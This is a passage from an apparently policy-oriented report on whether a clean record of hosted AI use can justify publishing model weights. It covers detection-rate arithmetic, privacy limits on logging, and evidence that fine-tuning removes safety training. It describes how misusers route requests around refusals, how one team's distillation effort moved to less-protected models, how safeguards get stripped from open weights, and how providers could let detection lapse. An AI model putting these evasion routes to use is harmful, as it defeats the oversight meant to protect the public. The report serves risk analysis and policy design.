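| 20% | 17% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 80% | 5% |
| 95% | 1% |

A clean record is persuasive only if q, the probability that monitoring would have found a problem if one existed, is very high. A q of 0.2 isn't especially pessimistic, since it could describe a service with a 40% chance that a capable attacker tries the relevant misuse during the period and a 50% chance that the provider recognises it. For harms that require changed weights, q is close to zero on an ordinary API, however good the monitoring.

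Whether waiting longer helps depends on why the earlier periods were quiet. Suppose the initial suspicion that a model is dangerous is 20%. If every six-month period brings an independent 20% chance of exposing a dangerous model, five quiet periods reduce the suspicion to about 8%. But if the first period was quiet because the relevant attackers never use the service, they won't appear in the next four either, and the suspicion stays near 17%, its level after the first period. A legal minimum of, say, a year of clean hosted use would apply equally in both cases.

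### Rare disasters

Relying on a clean record is easiest to justify for frequent, moderate harms such as fraud. If a model made fraud much easier, a large service would probably see signs of it within months, and the cases it missed would do limited damage. Thirty undetected fraudsters who each steal $10,000 cost their victims $300,000 in total, while thirty undetected attackers who each have a 1% chance of causing a $10 billion disaster represent an expected loss of $3 billion. The clean record would be the same in both cases because it limits how many attempts could have gone undetected but doesn't measure the damage one success would do.

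A clean record is also likely when the harm is rare, even if the model is dangerous. If publishing a model would lead to a catastrophic attack about once in fifty years, and hosted use carried the same risk, a six-month trial would have roughly a 1% chance of revealing it. Someone who began with a 20% suspicion that the model was this dangerous would lower it only to 19.8% after a clean trial. Özcan and colleagues give a clean record no weight, which is nearly right for events this rare.

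### Attackers who go elsewhere

Someone who knows that a provider is watching can choose another service. The developers of the chikungunya platform built this choice into their software. When Claude was likely to refuse a request, the platform sent it to a competitor's more permissive model, and the developers wrote a test that failed if certain biology prompts reached Claude. Anthropic also found a Chinese researcher who was building software to plan attacks on air defences. The researcher used Claude alongside a self-hosted model on an internal network, so Anthropic could see only part of the project.

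But some attackers use hosted models despite the monitoring and the risk of a ban. The threat reports describe Russian intelligence operations, criminal gangs and weapons engineers doing so, presumably because those models were better or more convenient than the alternatives. Hosted records are therefore more informative than they would be if capable attackers always avoided monitoring, at least while the best models are available only through an API.

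### Safeguards that keep the record clean

Anthropic found no misuse of its strongest models, Claude Fable and the Mythos class, apart from one attempt to copy their capabilities. A developer might present a nearly clean record like this to a regulator, but it has several explanations besides the models being harmless. Fable had been on public sale for only about two months of the period, Mythos was never open to the general public, and both had stronger safeguards than older Claude models.

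There is direct evidence that Fable's safeguards pushed misuse to other models. According to Anthropic, Z.AI employees tried to copy Fable's cyber skills by collecting its answers as training data. They gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results, then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model because they judged the protections weaker. In a separate case, a researcher planning bird flu experiments exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, all on Anthropic's weakest models, because classifiers on the stronger ones blocked the subject.

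So Fable's record reflects both the model and its filters, and anyone running a downloaded copy could leave the filters out. Better safeguards make a provider's record look cleaner but also make it weaker evidence about the model alone.

Blocked requests can supply some of the evidence that a clean record leaves out. If a service blocks 400 serious attempts to design a pathogen, nobody is harmed, but the attempts show that people want this kind of help and that filters are keeping them from getting it. A regulator that asked only about successful misuse would miss the most relevant data. The number of blocked requests can still overstate how many people are seeking dangerous help, because classifiers also block students, doctors and legitimate researchers, and one determined user can trigger hundreds of alerts.

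### A reason not to look

If a clean record earns a provider legal permission to publish a model's weights, the provider benefits from overlooking misuse. It could do this without falsifying anything, by keeping logs for a shorter time, hiring fewer investigators or defining "serious incident" narrowly.

Poorer detection makes a clean record more likely, even though the record is then weaker evidence of safety, and the effect could be large. Suppose a service has 20 serious misusers. If the provider has a 10% chance of detecting each one, it has a 12% chance of finding none of them. If it lets that detection rate fall to 1%, the chance of finding none rises to 82%.

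Disclosure practices give some reason for concern. Wan and colleagues note that publishing information about a model's risks could expose a company to lawsuits. They also found that OpenAI disclosed less about how it enforced its rules for o3 in 2025 than it had for GPT-4. Neither point shows that any provider has weakened its monitoring to improve its record. Providers already have reasons to monitor, since fraudulent accounts cost them money and a scandal could drive away customers. But a release rule based on a clean record would give them a new incentive to monitor less. It would make more sense to reward providers for a high, independently measured detection rate than for a low number of incidents.

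How much a provider finds depends on how deliberately it searches. When Anthropic examined thirty days of activity linked to state institutions in adversary countries, it found roughly 35 distinct biological research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have helped someone develop weapons.

### The case for hosted experience

In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked for views on open-weight models. OpenAI (2024) replied that it had released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 because it worried about uses such as writing phishing emails, and that seeing no significant misuse gave it the confidence to publish the full model's weights.

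The staged release of GPT-2 is a less helpful precedent for a hosted trial than it seems, because its early stages made the weights of smaller versions public. People could modify those versions and run them without OpenAI's filters, which made the trial more realistic than an API would have been. But OpenAI had no logs of this use and could learn of misuse only when it came to light in other ways.

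In 2020, OpenAI instead offered the much more capable GPT-3 through an API, partly to earn money and partly because it found future uses hard to predict and wanted to be able to restrict access if some proved harmful. OpenAI argues more generally that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab." In its comment to the NTIA, it says that several years of API access taught the company and others about the safety and misuse patterns of models at GPT-3's level, but it doesn't list the lessons.

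The threat reports support that argument. Anthropic added weapons development to its list of observed misuse after finding cases on its own service, then built new classifiers to detect it. Of the 832 cyber accounts, about 69% used AI to develop tools such as malware, while 6.5% used it to move from one compromised computer to others in the same network. The smaller group had higher risk scores on average. Evaluators would have had trouble guessing such findings in advance, and could use them to decide what to test before a release.

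Hosting also lets a provider act on what it learns. OpenAI worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and told the NTIA that this would have been impossible if the weights had been public, because the hackers could have run the models themselves. This is a good argument for hosting a model first, but it gives little support for treating the hosted record as permission to publish, since the provider could no longer see what the same hackers did once the weights were public. OpenAI asked for tests that include malicious changes to the model, and didn't propose that a clean API record should be enough.

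A bad record can be much stronger evidence against release than a clean record is for it. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of producing a certain kind of incident and a safe one has a 1% chance. One such incident then multiplies the odds of danger by 20. For the regulator who starts with a 20% suspicion, that raises the probability of danger to 83%, whereas seeing no such incident lowers it only to 17%.

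Anthropic's biological cases come close to this kind of negative finding. Its classifiers let through research on venoms and toxins that could lead to either medicines or weapons, because the company couldn't reliably infer a researcher's purpose from technical questions. It concluded that it could safely offer the most advanced biological capabilities only through programmes for trusted users. A developer that reached the same conclusion about its own model would struggle to justify publishing the weights.

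Some incidents deserve less weight. Fraudsters will use almost any capable model, so one more case of fraud hardly distinguishes a dangerous model from a safe one. The amount of help matters too. In the bird flu case, Anthropic judged that its weaker models had given mainly clerical help, and the researcher might have gotten the same help from a model anyone can already download. An incident counts most heavily against release when the model gave someone serious help that existing open models couldn't.

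## How privacy limits the monitoring of hosted use

Privacy contracts and laws tend to lower the share of misuse a provider detects, so a clean record is weaker evidence that the model was not misused. Some business customers have zero-retention agreements, under which the provider stores nothing they send. Others use the model through another company's cloud. Providers also often delete ordinary API logs after a month.

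### Traffic that leaves no record

Under zero retention, the provider's classifiers can still scan each request as it arrives, but they can't compare it with earlier ones. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* notes that some attackers send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work, and that an espionage or extortion campaign may be visible only as a pattern across many requests.

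For this reason, Anthropic stopped offering zero retention on its strongest models when it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's *Covered Models* now lists six models whose prompts and answers are kept for at least 30 days by default. Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, quotes a consultant who saw an "almost allergic reaction" to the change among companies, some of which are now looking at open models they can run themselves.

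In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, published in August 2026, OpenAI promised to keep offering zero data retention and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. About two weeks later, in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic announced a similar system and offered eligible customers zero retention on Fable until its system was ready. Under both systems, the customer can store the conversations, and the provider's software looks for patterns in them.

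OpenAI's API documentation and Anthropic's *API and data retention* set out most of the terms that applied in late 2026:

| Arrangement | Where conversations are stored | What the provider's staff can read |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, standard API | OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs, normally for up to 30 days | Logged prompts and answers |
| OpenAI, zero retention | Nowhere | Only images flagged as possible child abuse |
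| OpenAI, zero retention with Private Safety Processing | The customer's own storage | The same images, plus the category and severity of each alert |
| Anthropic, zero retention on older models | Nowhere, unless a classifier flags them | Flagged conversations, which Anthropic may keep for up to two years |
| Anthropic, strongest models by default | Anthropic's or the cloud provider's storage, for at least 30 days | Conversations that Anthropic's systems flag, through a small group of approved reviewers |
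| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer's own cloud storage | No conversation content |

A 30-day limit on keeping logs is a bigger problem for a release decision than for everyday enforcement. At the end of a six-month hosted trial, the provider can examine only about a sixth of the period in full. For the other five months, it has account records, alerts and whatever its classifiers flagged. If it builds a better classifier in month five, it can't run the new classifier on conversations from month one. It also can't tell from the older records how much misuse its classifiers missed, because it has deleted the conversations they didn't flag.

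The traffic that is hardest to review comes mostly from businesses, including those that build products for large numbers of other people, because consumer plans don't qualify for zero retention. OpenAI's hosted fine-tuning jobs don't qualify either. OpenAI's ordinary logs probably also under-represent foreign businesses, because it requires API customers who want their data stored outside the United States to get approval for special logging controls first.

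A developer's own telemetry may also miss use of its model through other companies' clouds. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that when customers use Enterprise Frontier Safeguards through Amazon Bedrock or a Google-managed service, the cloud company operates the safeguards and the data never leaves its environment.

As an invented example, suppose a provider catches 30% of serious misusers when it has logs and 5% when it doesn't, and that 40% of misusers are on zero-retention accounts. Its overall detection rate is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5% = 20%, so a clean record is compatible with about 15 undetected misusers. If misusers learn which accounts are logged and 80% of them end up on zero-retention accounts, the detection rate falls to 10% and the number of undetected misusers compatible with a clean record doubles to about 30. Providers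 vet customers before granting zero retention, which should keep some misusers out, but it didn't stop the chikungunya platform.

### Scanning, keeping and inspecting

Under a law that relied on records of hosted use, the provider would scan its own traffic, keep some of it as evidence, and let a regulator inspect it. Permission for one of these acts doesn't imply permission for the others.

Scanning conversations is the easiest form of monitoring to justify. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whenever conversations contain personal data, which they often do, so the provider needs a legal basis for scanning them. Preventing abuse can qualify as a "legitimate interest" if users' interests don't outweigh it. The principle of data minimisation limits the provider to the data it needs for that purpose, so looking for attempts to build weapons is easier to defend than a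 general review of what people talk about. For business traffic, the customer usually decides why and how to use the data, and the provider acts on the customer's instructions. A provider that uses the same data for its own ends takes on legal responsibility for that use and has to justify it separately.

US federal law is more permissive about scanning. The wiretap statute generally lets a party to a communication record it, and lets a communications provider monitor traffic when necessary to run or protect its service. Some states, however, require everyone's consent. Providers also get users' agreement to monitoring through their terms of service.

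Two more GDPR principles apply to keeping the conversations. Purpose limitation bars a company from collecting data for one purpose and then using it for an incompatible one. A provider that logged conversations to stop abuse would have to explain why it may also use them to win permission to publish its weights. Producing statistics from the logs would be easier to defend, because the GDPR makes allowances for statistical work with suitable safeguards. Storage limitation bars a company from keeping data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires, which makes it harder to justify holding six months of conversations for a later review.

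A statute could solve part of this by requiring providers to keep the data, since the GDPR allows processing that is needed to meet a legal obligation. But the requirement would have to be proportionate. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telecoms companies keep records of whom everyone contacted and when, but not what they said, for between six months and two years. A law that made AI providers keep every conversation would be harder to defend. One limited to certain models, risks and periods would have a better chance. The United States has no general federal limit on how long companies can keep personal data, though California bars businesses from keeping it longer than is reasonably necessary for the purpose they disclosed.

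Of those who might inspect hosted use, regulators face the most restrictions under US law. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 lets covered providers look at what they store but restricts what they can give to the government. They can't volunteer the contents of messages unless an exception applies, such as user consent or an emergency that threatens someone's life. To compel disclosure, investigators generally need a warrant for contents but can use weaker orders for basic account records. Congress wrote the Act with email and data storage in mind, and it is unclear how far the Act covers a conversation between a person and a model.

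The Constitution also limits government access to AI logs. Under Supreme Court decisions from the 1970s, people generally have no Fourth Amendment protection for records they hand to a company. The Court declined to extend that rule to long-term phone location data in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), and chatbot conversations can be just as revealing. Companies have Fourth Amendment rights too. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down a rule that made hotels show police their guest registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to challenge the demand before a neutral decision-maker. A law that gave a regulator access to AI logs would be safer from constitutional challenge if it provided for that kind of review.

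### The ChatGPT logs

The copyright case that The New York Times brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023 illustrates the conflict between monitoring and user privacy. The news organisations wanted ChatGPT logs as evidence, and OpenAI was deleting some of them. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order the company to preserve everything. She asked instead whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI objected that this would go against users' wishes and many privacy laws.

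By May 2025, OpenAI still hadn't committed to keeping its output logs without a court order. Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, therefore ordered the company to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user asked for deletion or a privacy law required it.

The court order applied to most ChatGPT plans and to ordinary API customers, but not to Enterprise and Edu plans or API customers with zero retention, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). There was nothing to preserve for the zero-retention customers, so even a very broad order did not fill the largest gap in the record.

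OpenAI appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein, and lost in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users wanted to delete their chats because they were infringing copyright. The same inference is reasonable for other kinds of misuse. If users can erase their history, those who misuse the service have more reason to do so than others, and the remaining logs will show less misuse than occurred.

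OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025 under an agreement between the parties. The agreement excluded requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK for privacy reasons (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*). OpenAI still had to keep a limited set of data from April to September. For about four months, a private lawsuit had overridden OpenAI's deletion promises to a very large number of people who had nothing to do with the case.

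The parties also disputed who could read the logs. The plaintiffs asked for 120 million conversations but accepted a sample of 20 million, with identifying details removed. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. Judge Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, and Judge Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. According to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), the courts thought users were adequately protected by the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details, and an order restricting how the parties could use the material. Judge Stein also stressed that ChatGPT users had given OpenAI their words voluntarily, unlike people whose phones the government had tapped.

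In March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs in addition to the sample, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July the news organisations asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*.

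A regulator reviewing a proposed release would face the same difficulty if it let the developer search its own logs and report the result, because the regulator couldn't check what the search had missed. The court's solution is a reasonable starting point, but it suits copyright better than misuse. A reviewer can look for copied articles one conversation at a time, but to find a cyberattack spread over forty conversations, they need to know that the conversations came from the same person. Removing identifying details may break that link. The provider could replace each name with a consistent code, but under the GDPR such data normally still counts as personal for anyone who can reverse the code.

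### What could replace reading everyone's conversations

The least intrusive remedy is for providers to publish aggregate statistics, such as the number of active accounts, the share of traffic under zero retention, and the number of alerts and bans for each type of misuse. These would supply the missing denominators and show how much traffic nobody could review. Users would lose very little privacy, provided that providers left out categories so small that someone might recognise a person or company in them. But the statistics can't show misuse that providers missed, and outsiders have to trust the providers' counts.

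Software can also analyse conversations without showing them to staff. In Anthropic's Clio, described in 2024, a model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details, and groups similar summaries. Analysts see descriptions of groups large enough to hide any one person. This helps them discover that many accounts are doing something unexpected, but it is poor at finding a lone expert attacker, because the minimum group size hides the attacker too.

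Private Safety Processing and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards are meant to restore monitoring across sessions. They recover much of what zero retention loses, but their alerts are weak evidence for a release decision. OpenAI learns the category and severity of an alert and can act against the account, but it can't read the conversation unless the customer shares it. An alert for severe cyber activity might mean an attack or an authorised security test. Anthropic sends its alerts to the customer's security team, which works well for stolen passwords or a rogue employee but less well when the customer is the one misusing the model. A law would have to specify how to count alerts that nobody outside the customer has investigated, because treating them all as harmless would make the record look good even if some involved misuse.

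Customers also have to pay for the storage and accept that the provider's software reads their data. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by the OpenAI engineer Tetali, discusses how to make a provider's promises about handling data checkable. Confidential computing isolates data in protected hardware while a program processes it, and remote attestation lets an outsider verify which program is running. A regulator might one day be able to confirm, without seeing any of a model's traffic, that an approved classifier had scanned all of it. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Updates look especially difficult because providers change their classifiers often and someone would have to approve each version.

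Independent auditors could read a random sample of raw conversations on the provider's premises, under a duty of confidentiality. This is the most direct way to check whether the classifiers miss misuse, but serious misuse is so rare that the sample would have to be enormous. If one conversation in a million involves serious misuse, auditors would have to review about three million to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Strangers, or at least software, would have to go through the private conversations of a great many innocent people. Auditors would learn more per conversation by concentrating on high-risk accounts and on conversations that the classifiers nearly flagged.

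Test accounts are a better way to measure the detection rate because they expose only the testers' own data. Testers can also open accounts under every arrangement in the table above, including zero retention and the other companies' clouds, and report a detection rate for each.

A provider could let most people use a model with little monitoring but require proof of identity for risky uses, such as advanced virology or penetration testing. Anthropic already restricts its Mythos models to approved partners. Identity checks make bans harder to evade and help a provider detect when one customer is using many accounts. However, users give up anonymity, some legitimate researchers can't produce the required documents, and the provider ends up storing identity documents that someone could steal. A front company or a bribed insider can still pass the checks, and the provider would still need monitoring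 to learn what verified users do with the model.

### What a clean-record rule would reward

If a law rewarded developers for clean records and left the monitoring to them, the easiest way to qualify would be to offer zero retention widely. Customers would welcome it, and competitors already advertise it.

The legislature could try to prevent this by requiring a very high detection rate. Developers would then have to keep more conversations for longer, connect accounts to real identities and let more people read the results. Users would lose privacy to inform a decision about publishing weights that many of them will never download. The most privacy-conscious customers, and anyone with something to hide, might also leave for models they can run themselves, which would make the remaining users less representative of the people who will later have the weights.

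To avoid the worst of both outcomes, a statute must set how much the developer has to monitor as well as what it has to find. It could list a few severe types of misuse, require monitoring across sessions for those types alone, set minimum and maximum periods for keeping the data, and have independent testers measure the detection rate under each arrangement. The developer would have to report all other traffic, including traffic on other companies' clouds, as unobserved and couldn't count it as free of misuse. The reports would then accurately show that some developers had observed too little traffic to prove much, and those developers would need to rely on other evidence.

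## Why hosted monitoring cannot show what fine-tuning would do

Suppose two models run on the same hosted service, and neither has ever given a user useful help with making a virus more contagious. One learned the relevant biology in training but refuses to provide it, and the other never learned it. The provider's logs could look identical for both. But if the developer published both sets of weights, someone could fine-tune the first model to stop refusing, while the same fine-tuning would extract little from the second.

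The general argument has four premises:

1. Telemetry samples the system as served. That system is the weights, including the effects of safety training, plus the provider's filters and account controls.
2. Publication removes the filters and account controls and lets anyone change the weights.
3. The danger of publication therefore depends on the most harmful model that someone could make from these weights with the money, skill and time they have. This can be called the reachable model.
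4. Nobody runs the reachable model on the provider's servers during an ordinary API trial, so it never appears in the logs.

If these premises hold, hosted monitoring is very unlikely to reveal a danger that depends on changes to the weights, and a clean record does not change the probability of that danger.

Records of hosted use still help in assessing the danger of releasing the weights. People who download the weights can leave them unchanged, so the published model can do at least as much harm as the hosted one. Any harm seen in hosted use is therefore possible after release, but a lack of incidents doesn't rule out greater harm.

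Logs can also contain evidence of a model's ability. If professional virologists keep getting poor answers to legitimate questions, the model probably wouldn't be much use to a weapons maker either. But that conclusion is based on how well the model does harmless work, which a regulator could measure more directly with a test.

### How little training removes a refusal

The gap between the served system and the models that fine-tuning could produce would matter less if safety training were hard to undo. Casper and colleagues report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that further training has consistently undone the best methods for making models refuse requests or forget dangerous knowledge, often within dozens of steps (small adjustments of the weights). Developers often claim that their new defences withstand training on thousands of harmful examples, but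 when other researchers attacked these defences, the best lasted several hundred steps. Even thousands of steps might take an attacker only minutes and cost only tens of dollars, though it is unclear how hard it would be to obtain suitable training data.

Fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards with little data. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes earlier work in which fine-tuning on 100 malicious examples removed a model's safeguards and left its other abilities intact. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), software for comparing a model with and without its safeguards, includes a training set of 51 harmful requests with answers.

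The broadest comparison, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models. The researchers scored each altered model from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly it answered harmful requests. They also required it to keep at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because a model that agrees to everything but answers badly is little help to an attacker. Without that requirement, one model's score on that test fell from 59% to 18%.

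Each of the 21 models, including five that researchers had hardened against attack, had at least one weakness that raised its harmfulness score above 0.74. One hardening method lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it also cut the model's general test score from about 45% to 18% before anyone had attacked it, so few developers would want to publish the result.

Most of these models were small, with eight billion weights or fewer. Preliminary runs on models with 32 and 70 billion weights produced similar harmfulness scores, so size alone doesn't seem to protect a model. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the difference in dangerous capability between a model with safeguards and the same model without them grows with size, since a larger model can do more of what its refusals would block.

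In September 2026 Anthropic tested Z.AI's GLM-5.3, a model near the frontier that was hosted before Z.AI published its weights. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that removing the model's restrictions made it comply with every harmful request in one set of tests. But attackers hardly needed to change the weights, because simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The same attacks failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Z.AI, so its comparison deserves some caution.

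Weaker safeguards hide less of what a model can do. If the comparison is right, hosted use of GLM-5.3 would therefore have been a better guide to its published weights than hosted use of a Claude model would be to Claude's weights.

People can also weaken safeguards by accident. Hossain and colleagues found that training on harmless data raised harmfulness scores with little loss of ability. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) cites evidence that the effect varies with the language of the training data and the language in which someone later questions the model. A hospital that fine-tuned a model on Portuguese clinical notes and checked its refusals only in English could miss the damage. An ordinary API trial wouldn't reveal this problem either, because its users don't train the model.

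Developers can try to make the model that fine-tuning could produce less dangerous by removing hazardous material from the training data. Tse and colleagues consider this one of the most durable defences, although a user can still give the model the missing information in a document. Logs from an API trial couldn't confirm that the filtering had worked because, as with the two virus models, a model that lacks the information and one that is trained to withhold it can look the same from outside.

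### Why one skilled team is enough

Monitoring records from a hosted model partly reflect how many users are capable of serious misuse. That number matters less once the weights are public, because one capable person can remove the model's safeguards and share the modified version with everyone else.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) measured this trade on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. It counted 3,471 models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed and another 8,164 compressed copies, which are easier to run on ordinary computers. Three accounts made 52% of the copies. Mostly different people do the two jobs, as only 24% of those who removed safeguards also made compressed copies. Users can download the resulting models without knowing how to do either.

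Stripping has also become easier. Until November 2025, it required a working knowledge of a model's internals. Then a free tool reduced the job to a single command, and the average number of newly stripped models rose from about 89 a month to about 338. If a developer had published a model in early 2025 after an uneventful API trial, the skill needed to misuse it would have fallen sharply within the year. The developer could not have predicted this from the trial's logs, because the tool didn't exist yet.

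Takedowns have a limited effect. One of the three large accounts has disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 compressed models, but 10a Labs reports that copies persist elsewhere. Stokel-Walker reports that in early October 2026 Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its creator had openly marketed for offensive hacking. Another altered GLM-5.3 from the same creator stayed up, with an advertised refusal rate of 7.5% on harmful requests.

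Stripped models have legitimate uses as well as harmful ones. The developer of the free tool told Stokel-Walker that it "turns a model into an answering machine". Some people have good reasons to want one, including Hugging Face's own staff, who needed help analysing an attack after commercial services refused. 10a Labs classified 25% of 1,643 public applications built around stripped models as explicitly malicious, and the rest could have served either legitimate or harmful purposes. But attackers can use the same downloads as everyone else. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026), a study of terrorist misuse for the Combating Terrorism Center, reports an "almost complete absence of guardrails" on the stripped models in its pilot tests.

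### What the developer can see after a download

By default, developers can't see how people use a model whose weights they have released. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish three places where people run open models: their own machines, rented general-purpose computers, and specialised hosting companies that offer a choice of models. Hosting companies know which models their customers are running, so a developer could ask them to help with monitoring, but anyone who wants to avoid these companies can use their own hardware.

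That leaves indirect signals:

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads and altered versions in public model libraries | How soon stripped versions appear and how widely they spread | Private copies, and what people do with any copy |
| Public code that uses the model | Whether people are building hacking tools or chatbots on it | Private code, and how much anyone uses the public code |
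| Reports from hosting companies | Suspicious accounts and requests on their servers | Everyone who runs the model elsewhere |
| Identifying marks in the weights, or statistical signs of ancestry | Which release an altered model came from | Models that investigators never obtain, and marks that someone has removed |
| Misuse of similar hosted models | What attackers are currently trying to do | Attackers who avoid hosted services |

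Counting modified models is a crude way to look for danger, because most people who modify a model have ordinary reasons. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that about 21% of downloads in its Hugging Face data went to fine-tuned versions of other models. Public code is more informative because it often includes a description of its purpose. But 10a Labs relied on an AI classifier without checking its accuracy against human judgements, and its survey covered only public pages on two American platforms.

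These signals arrive too late to affect the release that produced them, but they could inform the next one. If copies of a developer's previous model with the safeguards removed appeared within a week and spread widely, a regulator should expect the same for a similar successor. That history would be better evidence of what users could turn the successor into by fine-tuning than months of API use without incident.

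### Whether hosted fine-tuning closes the gap

A serious objection to the fourth premise is that a developer could offer hosted fine-tuning before publishing the weights, and the logs would then include altered models.

The provider monitors use and has the training data and a record of each fine-tuning job, including which account ran it and for how long. It can also test the fine-tuned model. OpenAI excludes fine-tuning jobs from zero data retention, so its record of them is more complete than some of its API logs.

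A provider could compare thousands of customers' models before and after training to learn which kinds of ordinary work weaken refusals. Such comparisons are probably the best available evidence about accidental damage, but the provider would need reliable measurements. Testers increasingly use AI models to grade the safety of answers, and *Lost in Refusal* examines how reliable one such grader is in different languages.

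The evidence about deliberate misuse is weaker, and its value depends on whether the provider screens the training data. If the provider does, the absence of harmful models may only mean that the screening worked, and that screening will no longer apply once the weights are published. Screening can also fail, because innocuous general-purpose data can weaken safeguards and still pass a check for explicitly harmful examples, as *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* notes. Researchers removed GPT-4's safeguards with 340 examples, even though OpenAI had never published its weights.

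The provider could instead accept any training data. Casper and colleagues expect that a developer using hosted fine-tuning as a step towards open weights would typically want few restrictions, to observe more realistic misuse. Malicious customers would then have little reason to disguise their data. The trial would be more informative but also more dangerous, because the provider would be running harmful models for real customers and relying on monitoring to stop misuse in time.

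Even without screening, the customers would differ from the people who download the weights. Customers have accounts and payment details, and they know that the provider can read their training data and report them to the police. Someone planning a serious attack would do better to wait, especially if the developer has already announced a release date. Moonshot promised Kimi K3's weights within days of unveiling the model, so an attacker had almost nothing to gain by experimenting under its supervision first.

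A hosted trial may also have too few customers to reliably include the rare people who would make the model dangerous. As an invented example, suppose that two million people will eventually download a model and ten of them have both the skill and the desire to turn it into something dangerous. Even if 2,000 hosted customers were a random sample of those downloaders, the trial would have only about a 1% chance of including any of the ten. After publication, just one of the ten could make a dangerous version and share it with the others.

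Hosted customers also have fewer ways to change a model. Kapoor and colleagues describe hosted fine-tuning as generally more restrictive and more expensive than working with the weights directly. People who have the weights can merge models, edit individual parts or train for as long as they like. Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that such limits matter. One carefully tuned defence cut a model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 against a deliberately weakened attack that used few training steps and only 2% harmful data. Against full-strength training, every version of the defences in that experiment ended with a score of at least 0.82. A provider can enforce limits only on its own servers, so a defence that works there may fail once the weights are public.

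A developer can learn more from hosted fine-tuning than from an ordinary API because it gives customers more scope for misuse, as Thinking Machines acknowledges. If a customer trains a dangerous model, the developer learns that the weights can be made dangerous. But even if no customer does, the developer still has to find out what a determined attacker could achieve. Its own staff or outside evaluators can investigate this by training the safeguards away themselves.

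### When the worst case is too pessimistic

Not everything that is possible with a set of weights is likely to happen. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Forkast, and a home computer can't run the full model at a useful speed. Tse and colleagues think misuse of the largest open models will be concentrated among well-resourced groups, because serving and fine-tuning these models takes substantial computing power and expertise. The trade in stripped models fits this view. In 10a Labs' survey, 41% of entries had between three and eight billion weights, which is small enough to run on a laptop or an ordinary graphics card. The number of new applications tracked how easy the models were to install more closely than it tracked the number of models.

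A dangerous capability doesn't automatically lead to harm. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits his earlier claim that, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, there was little public evidence of much change. As an example, he describes how researchers at Epoch AI used the model to build a web page that could take files from the computers of people who visited it in Firefox. A criminal would still have to put the page online and get victims to open it. But by the time he wrote this, at the end of October, a wave of serious software flaws and reported hacks had made him nervous about his position. He largely stood by it, though he was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for what was coming.

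Hardware costs are also providing less protection. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a four-to-seven-month lag in cyber capability, down from six to ten months in its earlier tests. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that individual hacking tasks cost the institute about $6 to run with GLM-5.2 and 28 cents with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Users don't need to own the hardware, because someone else can run the model and charge for access. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes underground markets that already sell custom models and AI-powered hacking services.

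Practical barriers to fine-tuning, such as hardware and skill requirements, deserve more weight for some harms than for others. Total losses from fraud or routine hacking depend on how many people try, so a regulator would overestimate those losses by assuming that everyone would use the most harmful model fine-tuning could produce. For a biological attack, even a few attempts could be too many, and the barriers would mostly exclude amateurs, leaving the well-funded experts whom hosted monitoring is least likely to catch.

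## Testing the model with its safeguards removed

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can run an adversarial fine-tuning test, in which it trains away the model's safeguards and measures what the altered model can do. The result depends heavily on how hard the testers try.

### Why asking questions is not enough

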